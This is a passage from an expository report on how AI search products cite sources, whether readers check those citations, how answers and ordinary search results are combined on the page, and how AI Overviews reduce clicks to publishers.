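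The absence of a match also proves little, because the model may have learned the same fact from text with different wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with code. When the variables had been renamed, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of snippets longer than about 15 tokens. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider that they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

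### Pages that systems read but don't cite

A page can also contribute to an answer without being cited. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* by comparing the pages in each system's search log with the pages cited in its answer. They used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, taken from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same question.

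According to the study's summary, Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four of them, though the study's table gives a median of five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of answers. But the study counts only links in the text, and Gemini returns its links in a separate record, so some of the 92% may reflect how LMArena displayed or stored the answers.

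Strauss and colleagues don't believe that OpenAI's GPT-4o models cited nearly everything they read, although the logs make it look that way. About 7% of the pages these models cited were missing from the logs, which suggests that OpenAI trimmed the logs before disclosing them. A system whose logs leave out uncited pages will appear more open about its sources than it is. The same problem affects the finding that 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's involved no search. Either those answers came from the models' weights, or the logs left out the searches.

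The researchers treated every page in a log as relevant, assuming the company had already filtered out irrelevant ones. But a system can read a page that doesn't affect the answer, and it may not cite a page that only repeats another. So the number of uncited pages is an upper limit on the number of sources an answer used without credit, at least when the log is complete. To find out which uncited pages affected the answer, someone would have to remove them and see whether the answer changed, as ContextCite does.

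Later work gives an incomplete picture of whether this has improved. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and 8.8% of the answers had no citation in the text. The share was 30% in Strauss and colleagues' data, but the questions and systems were different, so the comparison isn't good evidence of a trend. The 8.8% figure also doesn't cover pages that the systems read but didn't cite, which outside researchers often can't see. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), whose author runs a company that sells tools for improving visibility in AI search, acknowledges that it couldn't observe the systems' hidden queries, the candidate pages or which sources they read.

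### What kind of transparency each method provides

These methods differ in whether they help someone check a claim, see what the system read or learn what caused the answer:

| Method | What it makes transparent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citation | Whether a source supports the claim | The claim and the page |
| Search log | What the system read | A complete log from the operator |
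| Planting words | What attracts a citation, but not what caused the answer | Control over the documents |
| Changing facts | Whether the answer depended on the documents | Control over the documents |
| ContextCite | Which parts of the input affected the answer | Control over the documents and access to the model's probabilities |
| Source-aware training | A training document that may support the claim | Special training, and access to the document |
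| OLMoTrace | Which training documents contain the same words | The full training data |

People who use a commercial chatbot usually have only the first of these. They can't edit the pages it retrieves, and Abbas and colleagues note that the most capable closed models don't expose the probabilities needed to compare answers with and without the documents. The operator can run these tests, but outsiders would have to rely on it to report the results.

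## Whether readers check the citations

To check a claim that has an ordinary citation, readers have to follow the link and read the page, and browsing records suggest that they rarely do.

### How often people follow the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measures most directly whether readers check the citations. Pew, an American polling and research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 through an app they had agreed to install. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches. In April, the researchers ran each search again, saved the results page and compared its links with the next address the person had visited. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a link in the overview on 1% of their visits to results pages that had one.

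Readers could also check an overview by opening one of the ordinary results below it. They opened one on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when the page had no overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an overview (26% against 16%). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that these differences remained after they accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They don't claim that the overviews caused the differences, because the study wasn't an experiment.

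The 1% is a rough figure. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, the most that Google then showed on a desktop screen without another click. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), a study from the search-marketing field, found an average of 12 links per overview. If all 12 had attracted clicks at the same rate as the first three, the figure would be about 4%, though hidden links probably attract fewer clicks. The overviews saved in April may also have differed from the ones people saw in March. But some people click a link to read more rather than to check a claim, so even 1% may overstate how often people check.

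Newer figures come from surveys. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries in search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. In a survey described in a National Law Review press release, *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 46% of AI users said they check the sources by hand. This is consistent with the browsing data, since someone who checks one answer in fifty could also say yes. In the same survey, 72% said they turn to Google to check an AI answer. A new search can find evidence that the cited answer left out, but it may also return another AI summary.

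### What citations do to trust

People may trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they never look at them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, assigned at random. Some saw links that Google returned in a search for the text of the answer, and others saw links taken from earlier participants' questions.

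Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, which is only about 0.13 points above no citations. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.09. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

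Participants checked 9.8% of the answers that had citations, where checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. If so, people who already doubt an answer would be more likely to check it. But seeing an unsuitable address could also lower their trust, and a correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations. Participants who looked at a random citation didn't trust the next answers any less, so they don't seem to have concluded that the system was unreliable.

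*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence. It reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions about public affairs, such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised their trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and the increase was the same whether the references were valid or invalid (invented or broken, for example). When Li and Aral analyzed each question separately, the effect of references on trust was clear for three: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI.

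Participants in Li and Aral's study who saw references clicked more and spent more time on the answer than those who saw the same text without them, but they did not trust answers with valid references more than answers with invalid ones. Ding and colleagues' participants did trust answers somewhat less when the references were bad. This may be because Ding and colleagues used links from somebody else's question, which are often obviously off topic, while Li and Aral used invented references, which can look right.

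Both experiments used answers from systems that are now old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But the experiments mainly concern how people react to links, and a better model doesn't make a bad link easier to recognise. If anything, readers have less reason to check the links when a model is usually right.

### Why convenient answers are hard to check

Cited answers save people time, but checking them uses up some of the time saved. An early experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, shows how much time such tools can save. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length. They looked up the figures with either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

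People using the model averaged 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On the first four tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% and 92%). The fifth task required a car's cargo space with the back seats down, and the researchers chose a car for which the model tended to give the figure with the seats up. On that task, 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using search. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again. At the end, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

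The model saved about 1.8 minutes per task. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes to judge all the citations in one answer. The tasks were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a reader who checked every citation could easily lose the time the answer had saved.

How long checking takes depends on what the model has done to its sources. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, distinguish five kinds of answer, from plain excerpts to free summary. They based all five on the same sources and used GPT-4 to write every kind except the plain excerpts:

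| Kind of answer | What the system does with the sources | Average words | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Lists excerpts unchanged | 236 | 1 |
| Quoted | Joins exact quotations with a few words of its own | 57 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations without adding or removing information | 60 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | Condenses the quotations and draws conclusions that follow from them | 33 | 1.90 |
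| Abstractive | Also adds claims of its own without citations | 38 | 1.75 |

The researchers also tested Gemini and a system in which GPT-4 answered without sources and another tool added citations afterwards. Thirty-one annotators judged answers to 480 questions. They rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 3, and decided whether the citations fully supported each sentence. The researchers timed these decisions and compared each annotator's times with that person's average for quoted answers.

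Answers became more useful as the model moved away from its sources. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200% from the excerpts to the system that added citations afterwards. A scale from 1 to 3 doesn't allow an increase that large, so they probably mean the ratings more than doubled. Citation recall fell by more than half between the same two systems, to 43%. Checking a sentence from the system that added citations afterwards took about three times as long as checking one from a quoted answer.

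This system attached about three citations to each cited sentence, which may explain some of that extra time. Comparing quoted and paraphrased answers is more informative, because the paraphrases were made from the quoted answers and had only slightly more citations per sentence. Rewording alone added over 40% to the checking time.

One example shows what readers spend their time on. The question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations about the films and their directors, without a yes or no. Readers can check each quotation by finding the same words in the source, but they have to work out the answer themselves. The entailed answer cites three sources and gives the answer as no, because one director is Argentine and the other British. Most people would want to read this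 version, but to check it they have to find the relevant facts in the sources and repeat the model's reasoning.

Gemini's answers were about as useful as the entailed ones, but its citations fully supported only 15% of its sentences. That figure comes from a "double-check" feature that Worledge and colleagues tested in August and September 2024, so it is weak evidence about Gemini today. The entailed answers did much better, with citation precision of at least 95%, partly because GPT-4 selected the quotations first and wrote from them. So a system can give readers a short, useful answer with good citations, although the answer will still take longer to check than a quotation.

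### Whether a few careful readers are enough

Hardly anyone checks the footnotes in a scholarly book either. Scholars can still rely on footnotes to some extent because a few specialists check them, and an author who misuses sources risks a public correction. Perhaps cited answers also need only a few careful readers.

This depends on how many people see the same answer. If each reader has a probability p of checking a particular citation, and n people see it, the probability that at least one of them checks it is

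$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each reader has a 1% chance of checking a particular citation, 300 readers are enough to make it about 95% likely that at least one of them will. But an answer usually has several citations, and in the audit for *Synthetic Sources?*, answers with citations in the text had nine on average. If 1% of readers open one of nine links at random, each reader has about a 0.11% chance of opening a particular link, and reaching 95% takes about 2,700 readers. A popular book or encyclopedia article can have that many, but if only one person sees the answer, the chance that a particular citation is checked is 0.11%.

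Cited answers often change from one reader to the next. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) asked Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini the same 200 questions on each of three consumer topics once a day for nine days, and also repeated questions at ten-minute intervals. The systems' choice of sources varied substantially between repetitions. The cited pages had mostly stayed the same, so the variation came mainly from the systems. Sielinski works for an AI-visibility company. The study measured how often each website appeared, not whether the claims changed. But even if two answers make the same claim, confirming it on the page cited in one doesn't show that the page cited in the other supports it.

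Readers who check one product's sources also learn little about another's. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Grossman et al., 2026) found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, although all three are Google products.

The problem is probably worst for unusual questions. In Pew's data, Google produced an overview for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of searches with ten words or more. Other people are much less likely to type the same search when it is long, so Google is most likely to produce an overview when the fewest people will see it.

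Someone who does find a mistake also needs a way to warn others. A reviewer can publish a correction to a book, but there may be no lasting public copy of a chatbot's answer to correct. Audits partly fill this gap by estimating how often a system makes mistakes. But a reader who knows from Xu and colleagues' audit that about one claim in nine in AI Overviews lacked support still has to check the claim in front of them.

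An operator could collect readers' judgments and display them beside the answer. Li and Aral tested a simple version, a line giving the percentage of users who had found the answer helpful. They chose the percentages at random from a high range or a low one, and people trusted answers with high percentages more than those with low ones. Readers will therefore use such a signal even when it is meaningless. To be useful, the signal would need to come from people who had opened the sources, and to apply to the same claims and citations that appear in the answer.

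### Interface aids to checking

If readers will check only a few claims, an interface can help by pointing out which ones are doubtful. Spatharioti and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 120 people. Their software marked a figure in red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Some participants also saw green marks on the more probable figures. On the task where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people who saw no marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most of the gain came from people who saw a red mark and asked another question.

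The researchers made conditions favourable for the marks by choosing a case in which the model's wrong figure had a low probability and by arranging for follow-up questions to return correct figures. If a model assigns a high probability to a wrong figure, the reader sees a green mark and has even less reason to check.

Li and Aral got a less encouraging result. Highlighting uncertain passages made people trust the whole answer less, even when other passages were marked as certain. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, when a prompt to check should have made them do more of both. The tasks may explain the difference. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants had to make a choice and could ask the tool again. Li and Aral's participants mainly had to rate an answer, and with no decision to make, they may have found it easier to distrust the answer than to investigate it.

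General explanations seem to have little effect on trust. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's description of how its AI search works and of its strengths and weaknesses. On average, the description did not change trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. It combines warnings with reassurance, including a claim that "high quality web results" reduce hallucinations.

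Showing the supporting quotation beside each claim looks more promising, because readers can compare the two without opening a page. In Worledge and colleagues' study, quoted answers were the fastest to check, and only three of the 1,383 citations in a sample of these answers had a precision failure. In all three, the quotation was taken out of context. For example, one answer stated that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one, but the quoted words came from a multiple-choice question that asked students to judge whether statements were true or false. A reader who saw only the quotation would have missed this, so the interface should also show the surrounding text.

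The annotators in that study were paid to check every sentence. Quotations made their checking faster, but this doesn't show that ordinary readers would check more often. Testing that would require varying the interface for people asking their own questions and recording which citations they open. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such experiments on their live products, and that the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

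## Ways of combining cited answers with search results

Readers seldom open the links in an answer, but they can check it against pages the model didn't pick if ordinary search results are also in view. Some products show the answer and the results on one page, and others show only the answer. In 2021, before most of these products existed, researchers were already arguing about whether people would still need the results.

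### Whether a search engine should answer like an expert

Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Search*, start from the idea that people with questions would rather talk to an expert than read a list of pages. The four researchers worked at Google but presented the paper as a research proposal, not a product plan. They argue that search engines put a considerable burden on users, who must pick through possible answers. A language model can answer directly, but they call the models of the time "dilettantes" because these models learned statements without learning which documents contained them.

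Metzler and colleagues propose replacing the index with a single model trained to index, retrieve and rank pages. It would learn how words relate to each other, how documents relate to each other, and how words relate to documents. Each document would have an identifier that the model could read or write like a word. The model could then list the identifiers of documents relevant to a query, or write an answer to a question and include identifiers as references.

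Metzler and colleagues give the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns pages with short extracts, while an ordinary language model returns a fluent answer without showing where it came from. Their proposed system would set out the evidence on both sides with references, much as a good Wikipedia article does. They want such answers to draw on authoritative sources, show where the information comes from, avoid bias, cover different perspectives fairly and use language the reader understands. They acknowledge that much of this is unsolved, including how the model would learn about new pages and handle billions of identifiers.

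Lin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Musings About the Future of Search*, take the idea further. They regard web pages as a poor substitute for experts who don't have time to talk to everyone, because a page can't answer follow-up questions. For example, instead of reading Jeff's guide to restaurants in London, a visitor would describe their tastes to a model of Jeff and ask for a suggestion in Southwark. Lin and colleagues expect thousands or even millions of such models, so people would still need search to find the right one.

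Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, reply to Metzler and colleagues that getting an answer is only one of the reasons people search. People also want to learn what exists, compare options and work out what they need. Shah and Bender use a scheme of 16 search strategies, which combines four distinctions:

- whether the person looks for a known item or scans a list
- whether they want to select something or learn about it
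- whether they can specify what they want or would only recognise it
- whether they need the information itself or a description of what is available

An expert-style answer works best for someone who can say exactly what they want, such as the height of Mount Fuji.

An answer that merges a few web pages works less well for someone at risk of losing their home who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" Relevant pages come from government agencies, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list of results shows some of this range, so the person can begin to understand what kinds of help exist, but a merged answer hides it. Someone else might want the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse in the United States without realising that the right number depends on their insurance. A model might give one number and not mention this condition, while the web addresses in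 a list of results would at least show which hospital or insurer each number belongs to.

Shah and Bender identify three ways an answer can cut a search short. First, the answer sounds final and can confirm a false assumption in the question. In 2021, when asked for the ugliest language in India, Google named Kannada, which has about 40 million speakers. Second, an answer that combines several sources hides how they differ. Metzler and colleagues would present both sides of a controversy, but Shah and Bender think readers also need to know how much support each side has and from what kinds of sources. Third, a false answer can lead the person into a dead end that is hard to get out of.

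Shah and Bender's sequel, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), also defends "friction", a small amount of effort that lets people question what they find, refine their request or realise that they asked for the wrong thing. Shah and Bender want a set of tools for different kinds of search, with clear hand-offs between them, instead of a single expert. They also want search systems to be free of commercial incentives and open to democratic governance.

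### How the arguments have held up

Current systems give the kind of answer that Metzler and colleagues wanted, but they haven't replaced the index. Xu and colleagues say that AI Overviews are produced by a custom Gemini model working with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Chatbots that search the web also depend on an index. Source-aware training is closest to what Metzler and colleagues proposed, but so far it works only in experiments. An operator that has an index could show ordinary results beside every answer, so leaving them out is a design choice.

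Some of Shah and Bender's technical objections are weaker now. They wrote that nothing in the proposed design would reliably connect the text to the page it cites. Retrieval has made that connection much more reliable. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, the cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Shah and Bender also thought it was science fiction for a system to handle the question about the advice nurse as a librarian would. A current chatbot can ask which insurer the person has, but it may not, and a person who doesn't know that insurance matters won't notice the omission.

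NPR's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) recalls that Google's AI has made some absurd mistakes, such as advising people to put glue in pizza. Bender's *Information Access as a Public Good* (2024) treats the failures of AI Overviews as a vivid example of a general problem with using chatbots to find information. The more general objections in *Situating Search* would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. For example, an accurate, well-cited answer that names three eviction services doesn't show the reader that a fourth exists.

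Shah and Bender also saw no evidence that users had asked for expert-style answers. By May 2026, AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had over a billion users a month, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026). This suggests demand, although Google also steers people towards AI Mode from its search page. The numbers for AI Overviews are weaker evidence, because Google shows them whether or not users want them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews did not make users more satisfied.

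The sequel itself describes a study that counts against leaving people alone with a list of results. The study gave 89 adults a conversational agent that guided their searches for health information. When the task was to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria, 33% of the participants with low health literacy succeeded with the agent, and none succeeded with the search engine alone. People who can't find what they need in a list gain little from any extra freedom it may offer over an answer. The agent helped people search rather than answering in place of the sources.

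### Four arrangements and what each one hides

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, list many products that combine the two technologies. Google puts AI Overviews above its results, and Microsoft's Bing lets people send a query to the Copilot chatbot. ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat can search the web and cite what they find. The sequel to *Situating Search* adds uses in which the model writes no answer at all. These products and uses fall into four arrangements:

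| Arrangement | Who selects the sources | What the reader sees | What the reader doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary above the links | The operator's system for the summary, and the ranking system for the links | The answer, its citations and the results | Why the summary uses some pages and not others |
| Separate conversational mode | The operator's search system and model | The answer and its citations | The ranked results for the same question |
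| Chatbot that calls a search engine | The search engine proposes pages, and the model selects from them | The answer, its citations and sometimes the queries | Most of the pages that the model passed over |
| Model that rewrites queries, reranks results or annotates them | The search engine and the model, and then the reader | The results, with access to each page | Pages that the model moved down, and often the rewritten queries |

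For the question about eviction, a summary above the links gives the person a quick explanation, and they can still scroll down to the names of agencies and charities. If the summary mentions only legal aid and the results include a rent assistance fund, they can notice the omission, but only if they keep reading. Pew's browsing data suggest that people open fewer results when there is an overview.

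A conversational mode can ask where the person lives and whether the landlord has gone to court, then tailor its answer. This helps someone who doesn't know which details matter. But if the answer omits the rent assistance fund, the person won't find it elsewhere on the page.

A chatbot can run several searches and combine the results, so the person doesn't have to think of the right search terms. But if something relevant is missing from the answer, the person can't tell whether the search engine failed to return it or the model ignored it. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that hidden instructions from the operator, given at the start of a conversation, influence what kind of answer the model gives. They also note that the chatbot may cite a page that merely repeats another source, so the reader never sees the original.

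In the last arrangement, the model could turn the person's question into searches for "tenant legal aid" and "emergency rent assistance". The person then sees a wider range of services and chooses among them. The sequel to *Situating Search* notes that rewriting makes the process somewhat less transparent, but the system could reduce this problem by displaying the new queries. According to the article, little is lost when a model only classifies material, for example by grouping results by topic or identifying which meaning of a word someone intends. Search engines have long used models for these tasks and for reranking results. Reranking is more of a concern than grouping, because a page that drops from third place to thirtieth is almost as hard to find as one the model leaves out of an answer.

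The main disadvantage of a list is that the reader has to do more work. A list can also put a predatory organisation next to a legitimate charity. Shah and Bender accept that ordinary search engines are inadequate here, and they want tools that help people tell sources apart. A model could help by labelling each result as a government agency, a charity or a business.

An annotation can mislead even when every word in it comes from the source. In October 2021, a Google search about seizures displayed a box with text from a University of Utah page. The page listed things not to do when someone has had a seizure, but Google's extract left out the words "Do not" that introduced the list, so the box gave dangerous advice. The box gave readers no way to check that advice except a link to the full page.

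### When AI Overviews appear

Google's AI Overviews are the most widely seen example of a summary above the links. Google said in 2025 that over two billion people used them. The company says it shows overviews when they add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in their quality, and withholds them for sensitive, dangerous or rapidly changing topics. It doesn't publish the detailed rules, so Xu and colleagues inferred what they could from the searches in their audit.

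Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but the rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other searches. Among questions, the rate was 84% for those beginning with "how" and 73% for "why", compared with 48% for "who" and 40% for "did". Longer searches also produced more overviews, as in Pew's data. The rate was 3% for two-word searches and 58% for those of six or more words, and part of this difference remained when Xu and colleagues left out the questions.

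This pattern is almost the reverse of what Shah and Bender would recommend. They think a direct answer can handle a simple lookup, which is often what a "who" question is. "How" and "why" questions more often need an explanation that draws on several sources, and a "why" question usually assumes that something is true. Google may need overviews less for simple questions because its Knowledge Graph can already answer many of them.

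The rate also varied by topic, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Xu and colleagues take the 7.5% rate for politics as a sign of undisclosed editorial decisions. That is plausible given Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, but the figure alone doesn't prove it. Sports (9.8%) and travel (8.7%) were also below average, while health, another sensitive topic, had a rate of 26.6%. The rates by topic also don't account for how searches are worded. If people mostly search for politics by typing a politician's name, few overviews would appear even without a special rule.

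### Where the sources of AI Overviews come from

An overview's sources often differ from the results underneath it. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the domains an overview cited didn't appear on the first page of results. Only 31.5% were among the first five links, although five links couldn't include all eight of a typical overview's sources. The study compared only domains, so an overview may cite a different page from a site that appears in both places.

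Google says its overviews are grounded in top web results, so most people would expect more overlap. The system may be running additional searches, as Gemini does when it answers through Google's developer interface. If so, the results for a reader's own query would not include everything those searches found.

Cited sources that were missing from the first page of search results had a higher average credibility score (0.757) than those that also appeared there (0.724). Xu and colleagues took the scores from an existing set covering 11,520 domains, which combines several ratings by experts and members of the public. The scores run from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.000, the *New York Times* at 0.859 and Facebook at 0.407.

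Whether an overview's sources are more credible than the search results depends on how far down the page one looks. The averages for the overviews change slightly from row to row because the researchers could compare only searches with scores on both sides:

| Links compared | Sources cited in the overview | Search results | Advantage of the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
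| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The overviews' sources are clearly better on average than those on the full first page of results, mainly because the lower results bring down the page's average. Each first page had about 32 links, and half of all the links led to social media, video sites or forums such as Reddit, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. The overviews' sources score 0.017 lower than the first three links, which is a tiny gap on this scale, so someone who reads only the top results gets sources of about the same quality as the overview's.

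These comparisons leave out many sites, because only 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the search results had a credibility score. Xu and colleagues also repeated the full-page comparison with three other rating systems. The overviews scored higher on two of them and slightly lower on the third, though that last difference could be due to chance.

### AI Mode and the redesign of May 2026

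Google's AI Mode is an example of the second arrangement, the separate conversational mode. In May 2026, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode worldwide. *A new era for AI Search* also announced a new search box, which Google called the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years.

Google's new search box expands as people type, making long questions easier to enter. Its suggested queries are meant to anticipate what someone wants, not just complete their words, and a shortcut beneath the box leads to AI Mode. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that people can also add images, files, videos and open browser tabs to a search. Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026) described plans for agents that would follow topics or make reservations, with some features limited at first to paying subscribers.

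From 19 May, Google also let people worldwide, on desktop and mobile, ask a follow-up question below an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. According to NPR, all users get the same redesigned box, and people exchange tips online for avoiding some of the AI functions.

Xu and colleagues finished collecting data a month before the redesign, so their rates apply to the older page. If the new box encourages people to type longer questions, more of their searches will probably produce overviews. The suggested queries could also skew the results if they are leading, as happened in RARR's peach example. Suggesting a query is more transparent than rewriting it in the background, because people can read the suggestion before they accept it. But they may not realise that a small change in wording can lead to different evidence.

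The follow-up feature moves people from a page that includes ordinary search results to a conversation that doesn't show those results alongside the answer. This is convenient for someone who wants to clarify a point, but the more questions they ask, the further they get from the list they could have used to check the first answer.

### Which designs keep search as an independent check

For search to work as a check on a cited answer, the results should be based on the reader's own words, and the model that writes the answer shouldn't choose them. The reader should also be able to see them without starting a new search. A summary above the links can meet these conditions, because Google ranks the results separately from the summary's sources. Some overlap between the two is helpful, since readers can find a cited site in the results and see how highly it ranks. But if the overlap were complete,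 the results would repeat any errors in the sources and give the reader no new evidence.

The two parts of the page are still not fully independent, because both depend on Google's index. A web page that isn't in the index can't appear in either part. A second search engine with its own index would be a stronger check, but readers would have to open it themselves.

Conversational modes and chatbots usually don't provide this kind of check within the answer, but a reader can run a separate search, preferably with a neutral question. A model that only rewrites queries leaves readers free to judge the sources. If the same model also writes an answer, a wrong guess about what the reader meant will affect both the answer and the results. The system could avoid this by keeping results for the original query.

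The best arrangement also depends on what the person is trying to do. This table applies the reasoning of Shah and Bender's two papers to the four arrangements, so its recommendations are inferences and not experimental results:

| Kind of search | Example | Suitable arrangement | How the reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | The height of Mount Fuji | Summary above the links | Glance at the first results |
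| Forgotten name | A film that the person can only describe | Chatbot | Search for the title |
| Computer code | The same instruction in another programming language | Chatbot | Run the code, though it may still have security flaws |
| Personal choice | A mattress | Results with filters and labels | Compare several products |
| Unfamiliar range of options | Help to avoid eviction | Rewritten queries that the person can see, with labelled results | Open the organisations' own pages |
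| Need that depends on personal details | An advice nurse | Conversation that leads to a list of results | Look for the name of the insurer on the page |
| Risky medical question | Drinking alcohol while taking OxyContin | Results from medical authorities, with any summary quoting them in context | Read the full advice or ask a pharmacist |

Shah and Bender use the medical question to show why the form of a query isn't enough to choose an arrangement. The question looks like a simple lookup for a number of drinks, but a confident wrong answer could injure the person asking.

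People also change strategy during a search. Someone may browse mattresses to learn the options, then search for one model by name, and finally ask about its warranty. This is why Shah and Bender want clear hand-offs between tools. Google's follow-up feature is a hand-off from the results page to a conversation. AI Mode could make checking easier by offering a hand-off in the other direction, such as a button beside each claim that turns it into a neutral question and runs an ordinary search.

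## What happens to the sources when readers stop clicking

Cited answers and the ordinary searches people use to check them both depend on people continuing to publish pages worth finding. Many publishers fund their work with revenue from the visits that search engines send them. If summaries make those visits unnecessary, language models could eventually lose the sources they cite.

### The exchange of content for visits

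For about two decades, publishers let search engines index their pages and got readers in return. They could show those readers advertisements, sell them subscriptions or turn them into regular visitors. Sadeddine and colleagues note that publishers tolerated and even encouraged indexing for this reason, but see no such exchange between publishers and the companies that provide language models.

An earlier version of this dispute concerned news aggregators such as Google News, which show headlines and short extracts. The research reviewed in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) mostly found that aggregators helped publishers. For example, Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain. But a summary, unlike a headline, may tell people all they wanted to know and leave them no reason to open the article.

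Google argues that its AI Overviews help publishers too, because people find things more easily and reach useful pages through the links. It also claims that the visits websites still get are higher quality. Pew's browsing records can't show whether Google is right, because searches that produce an overview differ from those that don't.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by removing overviews for randomly chosen people. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who searched with Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview and moved the results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. In the first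 two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

The extension also noted when it had deleted an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups. The figures are average clicks to outside websites per search, not counting advertisements:

| Searches | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
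| – at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

When Google produced an overview, seeing the overview reduced clicks by 38%. It raised the share of searches that ended without such a click from 54% to 72%, an increase of a third. When Google produced no overview, the extension had nothing to delete and the two groups clicked about equally often, so it is unlikely that the groups simply had different habits. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports slightly larger effects from a revised version of the analysis, with 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without one.

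The 38% applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 42% of the total. Across all searches, the loss was about 19%.

The links inside the overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks. In an article for ProMarket, a site about competition policy, Agarwal and Sen report that these links brought in only about 8% of all clicks. The researchers also found no sign that overviews led people to search more often, which could have helped websites. Their estimate of the number of searches is imprecise, so the total number of clicks is more informative. On searches that produced an overview, people made about 16 clicks in two weeks when they saw the overviews and about 24 when the extension hid them.

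Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect. But the experiment didn't vary their position, and Google may place them lower for different kinds of questions, so the result doesn't show that Google could restore the clicks by moving its summaries down.

The results also count against Google's claim about quality. People who clicked through from a page with an overview spent no more time on the website, and were no less likely to leave immediately, than people who hadn't seen an overview. Both groups also rated Google about the same, with averages of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The survey didn't test whether people had found correct answers or saved time, so it could have missed benefits they didn't notice.

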